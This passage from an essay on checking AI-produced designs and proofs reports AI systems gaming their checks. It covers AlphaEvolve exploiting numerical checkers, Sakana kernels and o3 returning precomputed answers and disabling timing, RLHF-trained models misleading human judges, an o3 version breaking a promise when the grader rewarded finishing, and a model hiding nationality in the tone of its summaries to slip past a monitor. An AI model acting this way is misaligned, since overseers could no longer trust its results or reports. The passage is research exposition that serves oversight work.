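Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His software tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to climb. Ofria realised that the isolated test always used the same inputs, and that programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly the rest of the time. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that used a faster method only some of the time, at random, so that one that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

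In both cases the person who wrote the test found the flaw. Feldt only had to inspect a suspicious score. The scores in Ofria's test looked normal, and he noticed the flaw because he was also recording what the programs did outside the test.

Good mathematicians write flawed tests too. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs that construct mathematical objects, and a checking program scores each object. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao and three co-authors applied it to 67 problems. Setting up a problem usually took them at most a few hours. Tao wrote in a November 2025 blog post that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding ways to exploit their checkers.

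One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. If a checker ignores differences below a billionth, for example, and all the corners lie within a tenth of a billionth of one another, it counts all the distances as equal. The mathematicians saw that this did not solve the intended problem and recommended exact arithmetic for such problems.

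For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor, the researchers anticipated that checking the sofa's position only at certain moments could miss it passing through a wall in between. So they gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. The resulting score is sometimes too low for a good shape, but it can't overvalue a bad one. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three other problems, still leaves it to mathematicians to make sure that the score reflects the mathematics they intend.

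### Sakana's faster GPU code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors (GPUs). The company claimed the system could deliver performance gains of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Sakana published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them.

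Outsiders found the problem within days. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, traced it to a subtle error in the code and noted that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have been a warning. The company admitted the same week that its system had found a way to cheat. In some cases, a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let kernels skip the correctness check. Sakana's statement, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), thanks a reader known as main_horse for testing the kernels.

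An exploit of this kind can be very simple. To check a kernel, the evaluation program first calculates the right answer by a slower method. If that answer is still in the GPU's memory, the kernel can return it without computing anything. It then appears both correct and extremely fast.

Comparing the reported times with a rough physical limit would have exposed the most extreme results without any rerun. A GPU that reads three trillion bytes a second needs at least a third of a millisecond to read a billion bytes of input from its main memory. If a kernel has to read that much and is timed at a hundredth of a millisecond, it can't have done the work. The limit doesn't depend on the evaluation code, so a bug there can't change it.

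Sakana's mistake is one of several such cases. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to speed up a kernel. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an outsider's attempt to repeat the finding on the task its author judged easiest to exploit, which also rewards a shorter running time. In 2026 the people who run Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, were still removing offending entries and patching individual checkers, and similar exploits keep appearing in other benchmarks.

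### Google's disputed chip layouts

Sakana published its code, so the argument was over in a week. The argument about Google's chip layouts has lasted for years, largely because outsiders could not repeat the original test.

The positions of a chip's large blocks, such as its memories, affect its speed, size and power use. There are too many possible layouts to try them all, so engineers combine automated tools with visual judgement, as the Kempner Institute's *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"* explains. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system trained by trial and error, which Google now calls AlphaChip, could place the blocks in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human experts. During training, the system scored layouts with a quick formula based on wire length, wire crowding and density,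 because fully evaluating each one would take too long.

Google used the layouts in its AI processors but didn't release those designs, which are commercially sensitive. It published code in 2022. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts missing from the code and tested the method on public designs. In their 2023 paper, a commercial tool and an older search method called simulated annealing often did better than Google's method. They also found that the quick formula poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. Igor Markov, of the design-software company Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper had left out information needed to judge its comparisons.

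Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team hadn't tested the published method. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, although this step is central to the paper's claim that the system improves with experience. They said the team had also used a twentieth as many machines to collect practice layouts and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on older types of chip. Kahng's side answered that Google had itself reported, on its code page, results without pre-training that were as good as the paper's on one public design. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, publishing an addendum in September 2024. Google released a pre-trained version of the system the same month.

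Google is right that an under-trained copy can't show that the original fails, and its processors with AlphaChip layouts do run in its data centres. But nobody manufactured the same processor with a layout from the best rival method, so the working processors show only that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to use, not that they are better. The critics are right that settling this requires designs that both sides can run, the same amount of computing for each method, and final measurements of speed, area and power instead of the quick formula. Without Google's training designs, they can't tell whether their results differ because the method is weak or because their copy of it is.

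### What separated the good tests from the bad

| Design | What scored it during the search | What checked it afterwards | If it fails in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | The chip itself | Other temperatures and positions, where it got worse | Reload the chip |
| Satellite antenna | Simulator | Test chamber, then flight | No repair in orbit |
| Princeton's radio chips | Neural network | Measurements of manufactured chips | Manufacture a new batch |
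| Gravitational-wave detectors | Simulator | Physicists' analysis, with nothing built | Years of rebuilding |
| Aircraft brakes | Simulator | The researcher's own inspection | A crash, if anyone had built them |
| Sakana's kernels | Evaluation program | Outsiders running the code | Go back to the old kernel |
| Google's layouts | Quick formula | Google's own design tools and working processors | Cheap to redo before manufacture, expensive after |

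The successes and failures came from much the same kinds of search, and several of each relied on a simulator. Unlike the aircraft brakes, the antenna was also measured in a test chamber, where a bug in the wire simulator could not affect the result. Repeating a flawed test is much less useful, although even that helped in Sakana's case, because the two results disagreed.

Even an independent check can mislead if it covers only some of the conditions of use. Thompson's circuit had the most realistic test in the table, since every candidate was scored on real hardware, but it still depended on one patch of silicon at one range of temperatures. The antenna passed a good test for an orbit that NASA then abandoned, and the team was able to replace it because someone had written down which angles the new orbit required. An overseer who doesn't understand a design can still list the conditions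 it will meet and measure it under each of them. It's harder to anticipate conditions that aren't on the list. Engineers can use their understanding of a conventional design's mechanism to predict what might make it fail, but they may have no such guide for an unexplained design.

A design needs more checking when its failure can't be undone. Suppose a design has a 5% chance of a hidden fault. If the fault means switching back to the old version, which costs $200, the expected loss is $10, and it may be sensible to just try the design. If the fault destroys a $20 million satellite, the expected loss is $1 million, which would justify a lot of time in a test chamber.

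Replacing a faulty kernel takes minutes, but someone has to notice the fault first. A kernel that returns slightly wrong numbers is harder to catch than one that crashes, and it could corrupt weeks of calculations that depend on it. Running the old kernel alongside the new one on a random sample of real work, and comparing their answers, would catch most such faults early, though it would use up a little of the speed the new kernel was supposed to provide.

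## Mathematical proofs that computers can check and people cannot read

Running an old program alongside a new one catches a fault only after it has happened. A mathematical proof can rule out the fault in advance, for every possible input. Until recently, someone had to read a proof to know whether it was correct. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, although nobody had read it from start to finish. They accepted it because a computer had checked every step, which was possible because the proof was written in Lean, a formal language for proofs.

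### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces the language with a theorem stating that 2 = 2. Someone who hasn't yet written the proof can type "sorry" in its place and keep working, so a file can look finished without proving anything.

Lean treats a statement as a type, the programmer's word for a kind of data, and a proof as an item of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. For example, a proof of "if 84 is divisible by 6, then it is divisible by 3" takes a proof that 84 is divisible by 6 and returns a proof that it is divisible by 3. If someone gives the function a proof that 84 is divisible by 4 instead, Lean reports an error because the types don't match. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps.

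A small program called the kernel checks every step. (It is unrelated to the GPU kernels that Sakana's system wrote.) It applies the same checks whether the steps came from a careful mathematician or a guessing language model. Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Three are standard: two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can choose an item from any collection that isn't empty, and objects declared equivalent, like 1/2 and 2/4, become equal. The list also includes any leftover "sorry".

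Kernels can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is probably absent from the others. This doesn't help if the logic they all implement is flawed, so Breitner created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. This formal proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

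People used to write formal proofs by hand, which made them rare. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

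### What people still have to check

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Does the theorem, as written in Lean, mean what mathematicians mean by it in words? Does the code compile? Does it prove that theorem and not some other one? And is the proof genuine, or does it take advantage of a bug in Lean? Computers can answer the last three, but a person has to read the formal statement to answer the first.

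Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. The error is easy to miss. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody will be able to prove it, so it does less damage than a statement that is accidentally too easy to prove. Suppose someone tried to fix the error by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be above 0 but mistakenly also required them to be below 1. Lean would then accept a very short proof, because no natural numbers meet both conditions.

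Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions didn't leave a group off the list, because an omission would have made the theorem false and the proof would have failed. But it doesn't rule out definitions that let in too much, since those would make the theorem easier to prove.

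Lean code may also prove something other than what readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI, many of them with Lean code. Out of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Three researchers also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

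### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says where the function equals zero, and this limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation, it says:

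For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Even this short statement takes some expertise to read. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians already understood. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there.

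On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for the related family of Dirichlet *L*-functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments.

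There was no paper; Alpöge said a prose version had run past 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. He later called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also admitted he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that has worked on Lean since 2023, endorsed the declaration. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers had also written a separate file that contained only the statement of the hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Without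 this comparison, somebody could have hidden a changed definition of the zeta function among the 17 million lines.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. An up-to-date version of the proof checker con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. No checker found an error, but older versions of con-leche and a related program had given no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the code.

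Maier mentions that the proof, combined with earlier formal work, also yields Robin's inequality. According to this inequality, the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where e^γ is about 1.781. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It involves no complex numbers, so it is much easier to see that its formal version means what it should. An overseer who can't follow a long formal statement could ask for consequences that are simpler to read.

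A proof that people can read can evidently still take a long time to judge. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. According to Torres, within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems and told Vakil about them.

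### What a proof is for

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof and gain understanding from it. Most knowledge depends on trusting others, but in principle a mathematician can go through a proof alone and see why the theorem is true. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. The standard defence is that one could always turn these proofs into formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

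Part of this objection concerns trust. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Most people who accept the Riemann proof are making that appeal. But anyone who has a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download Sutherland's files and run the check without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. They would still rely on the people who wrote the checkers and vetted the definitions. Mathematicians already rely on referees when they cite a long paper from another field, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

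The objection about understanding is much stronger. Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). A mathematician who knew why could try to adapt the argument to the many related functions that Alpöge's proof doesn't cover.

Others value certainty first. For Hales, mathematics matters because of its consistency and unparalleled reliability. The research blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result on fluid flow because Lean hadn't finished verifying it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares formal proofs to software. Nobody can explain a chess program's insights by looking at its neural network, but people still accept that the program beats grandmasters.

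Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a middle position. He thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but he wouldn't regard the work as done if he still didn't see what made it true. This seems right, and it makes "empty triumph" an overstatement. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then X" became "X" when the proof passed its checks, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

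In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) explains why the theorem alone may still disappoint people. He describes one of his best results as easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later made his reputation by using one of those definitions to solve a classic problem. By his account, mathematicians get credit for hard theorems and almost none for definitions or explanations. This worked tolerably well while proving a hard theorem usually required new understanding. If an AI system can produce the theorem without passing on any understanding, counting theorems is no longer a good way to measure understanding, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

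Bessis also once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would work it out, but now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. An unreadable AI proof might have the same effect, because it settles the question and leaves only the work of explaining it. The Riemann hypothesis is too famous for that to happen. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the number theorist talk about the proof. A minor result among OpenAI's 722 papers could wait much longer for someone to explain it.

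### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Some proofs may be unreadable only because they are badly written. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that how easy a proof is to understand depends largely on its length relative to a library of ideas that readers already share. Suppose a 500-line argument appears 200 times in a proof. Stating it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time would cut 100,000 lines to 700. An AI system that never introduces the lemma produces a correct proof that is far longer than necessary. Letovsky therefore asks whether a clearer proof equivalent to the AI's may exist.

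A far shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared on November 25, five days after the release, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted one they had produced with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it. Sernau's team also made an edition for people to read, which has about 300,000 lines. So length matters, but the shortest version isn't the clearest. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria. His measure also depends on the reader, since replacing a page of argument with the name of a standard theorem helps only those who know the theorem.

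Prose explanations have come more slowly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits certain sums over the primes. Analysis then shows that no zero can have a real part above 1/2. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function pairs each remaining zero *s* with another at 1 − *s*, so none of them can have a real part below 1/2 either.

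The hard estimate is the part that people still can't read in full. As of November 22, Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduced the estimate to thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean code fills these gaps, so they cast no doubt on the theorem.

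Readers may need a long time to fill the gaps themselves. According to a number theorist whom Torres cites, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of it.

It matters less that people cannot read a formal proof when they already understand the theorem. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. Hales puts its length at about 500,000 lines before pruning and about 200,000 after. The formal proof followed one that Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators had written for human readers, so nobody had to learn the ideas from the code.

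The company that releases a proof can also make it easier to read. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic had a Lean proof, and two of its mathematicians also studied the argument and wrote a concise note for experts. An AI system can sometimes do the rewriting. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes a commentator who says that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, but that Claude produced a better-written version of one when asked. A rewrite needs checking too, because Lean has verified only the code.

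### Proofs about software

Computer programs follow exact rules, so people can prove things about them as well. Breitner's con-leche, a program that checks proofs, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false one, but that is the only property the proof covers. A program that rejected everything would also have this property, so it doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. Older versions gave no verdict on the Riemann proof.

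A proof may also cover only some inputs. Suppose engineers prove that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 characters. Testing couldn't establish that, because there are too many possible inputs to try. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers on the shorter ones.

People can easily leave something out of a specification. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts lists requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody could write a complete list of conditions for a web browser, whose users want it to be convenient and to protect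 them from fraud.

### Questions without a formal statement

Most questions that reach an overseer are harder to state formally than whether a program sorts a list correctly. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new treatment is worth using. To state that question formally, someone would have to define "worth using" exactly, including how many extra months of life justify a given side effect. Doctors and patients disagree about that, and a definition would impose one answer on all of them. The answer also depends on what the treatment does in human bodies, which no one can derive from axioms.

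An overseer could ask an AI system to write the formal statement too. But the overseer would have to judge whether the statement captures the question, and if the definitions run to thousands of lines, that may be as hard as following the solution. Reward hacking is also a risk, because a system rewarded for proofs that pass the checker would do best by choosing statements that are easy to prove. AlphaEvolve exploited faults in numerical checkers, but here Lean's kernel might work perfectly and still offer no protection, because the fault would be in the statement. It is safer for people to settle the statement before the search begins, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

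Often the best an overseer can do is separate out the part of the problem that can be stated exactly. For an insulin pump, engineers could prove that the software never commands more than the maximum dose a doctor has entered. They would still need measurements to show that the motor delivers the dose the software commands, and a doctor to choose the maximum.

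## Training a model to stay within what its overseer can assess

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty of judging unfamiliar solutions by training an AI system not to produce them. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more common. The grader can score outcomes (such as whether a program passes its tests), approval (how good an action or answer looks to an overseer), or both.

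Training on outcomes can lead a system to strategies that no overseer would have proposed, some brilliant and some that exploit the grader. Training on approval gives it little reason to look for either kind, because a strategy gets no extra reward unless the overseer recognises it as good. But overseers sometimes approve bad work, so training on approval is not necessarily safer.

### More convincing but no more correct

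Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to give answers people approve of. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers.

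Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly. For the reading task, the researchers tried two ways of rewarding the model, one based on chatbot users' general preferences and one based on people's ratings of answers to this kind of question.

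| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, task ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the middle column, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false acceptance can't be due to the trained model failing on harder questions.

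The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

This evidence is about training on approval. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The programming reward is harder to classify. It was technically based on outcomes, but it tested so little that it had much the same weaknesses as a hurried reviewer. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available, to imitate judges in a pilot study who had written only two or three simple tests per program.

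### Learning what the grader wants

A system trained on outcomes may also learn to pursue a high score from the grader for its own sake. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, such a system behaves exactly like one trying to do the task properly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of system by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

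Højmark and colleagues took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred programs with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies use the grader's preferred style, the model is following the grader over OpenAI's leaders. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

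If *R*₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader is said to favour it, and *R*₂ is how often when the grader is said to oppose it, the gap is

Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader. The gap is measured in odds because percentages have little room to move when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The gaps between those rivals changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

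Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and the leaders wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap between the two conditions grew from 0.75 in the early version to 4.21 in the late one. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a report, showed a similar change.

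The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of these documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which is worrying because it may not stay honest when nobody is grading its work.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known authority and tested whether the method could identify it. It mostly could, but on three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users still seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader beforehand. Whether or not they are right, the trend within one training run is better evidence than the size of any single gap. The results also come from unfinished versions of an older model, and might have been different after safety training.

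If a system behaves this way, punishing each bad strategy that the overseer notices may only teach it what the overseer checks. A safer method would have to work even when the overseer doesn't notice a bad strategy.

### How MONA changes the reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. For example, it might write very easy tests for a program and then write a poor program that passes them.

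Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and those that follow:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, *A*₁:

*r*₁ + *A*₁.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The system can therefore still learn to make plans, but only ones that look promising to the overseer in advance. It gets no credit for setting up a later reward in a way the overseer doesn't understand.

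Suppose a system writes a set of tests and then a program, and a grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. The grader gives 0.9 to both an easy set and a thorough set. The program then earns 1.0 if the tests are easy, because it passes all of them, and 0.6 if they are thorough, because it passes 60%. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5, so the system learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both sets earn 0.9. The grader still hasn't noticed anything wrong with the easy tests, but training no longer favors them.

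### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA version earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

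In the second experiment, the model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time.

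The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data, the summary described the applicant's finances favourably. For an English applicant with identical finances, who should be rejected according to the data, it warned of an "extremely low margin". When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed the same after the change, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

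The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. If cheating takes 30 steps and playing properly takes 10, cheating earns 1.70 points and playing properly earns 0.90. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to cheat, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, agents had to plan further ahead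 to do well. Even with large errors, agents within a certain range of planning distances did the task well without learning to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a multi-agent auction, where they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried various ways of signalling but never settled on one, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### Why results must stay out of the approval

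Using real results to decide what to approve can bring back hidden signals. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the job from each summary and based the summary's approval on the resulting decision. The model again hid nationality in its summaries, because a summary with the right tone led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision.

Asking better-informed people to predict the results can fail in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who sets up a prediction market, where traders bet on how each application will turn out. If some traders noticed the code in the summaries and correctly bet that the model would score well, the overseer would reward the code without knowing it was there.

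MONA depends on the overseer predicting which steps will help, and other evidence suggests this is hard for unfamiliar work. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' first scores barely predicted how well research ideas would turn out. Training on such inaccurate approval would steer a system towards ideas that merely sound exciting. The grid experiment doesn't test this, because its random errors don't consistently favour one kind of plan. MONA makes most sense when the system could corrupt the measurement of results and the overseer can still predict reasonably well which steps will help. An overseer with an accurate test that the system can't influence has much less need for it.

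### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA can do more than copy people. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the score an expert could expect to achieve by taking over after the system's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that maximises its reward under this approval will do at least as well as the expert. A chess program trained this way could examine every legal move and choose the one that leaves the expert in the best position, even if the expert would have missed it.

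However, the system can't learn plans whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make AlphaGo's move 37 "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve, because the foresight behind it surprised people. The loss may be smaller if an overseer can recognise a good idea after seeing it, as Fan Hui did within seconds of seeing move 37. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the system explain an action before the overseer approves it, but warn that this makes it easier for the system to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one.

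That would be a single-step reward hack, which MONA does not prevent. Other examples are the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found, and a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. That may be easy for a loan application, but an AI system could present a whole research programme or a thousand-page proof as a single step.

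Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that reward hacking did limited harm and that the lost performance was a real drawback. They suggested it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, and for future systems in which people may be unable to detect reward hacking.

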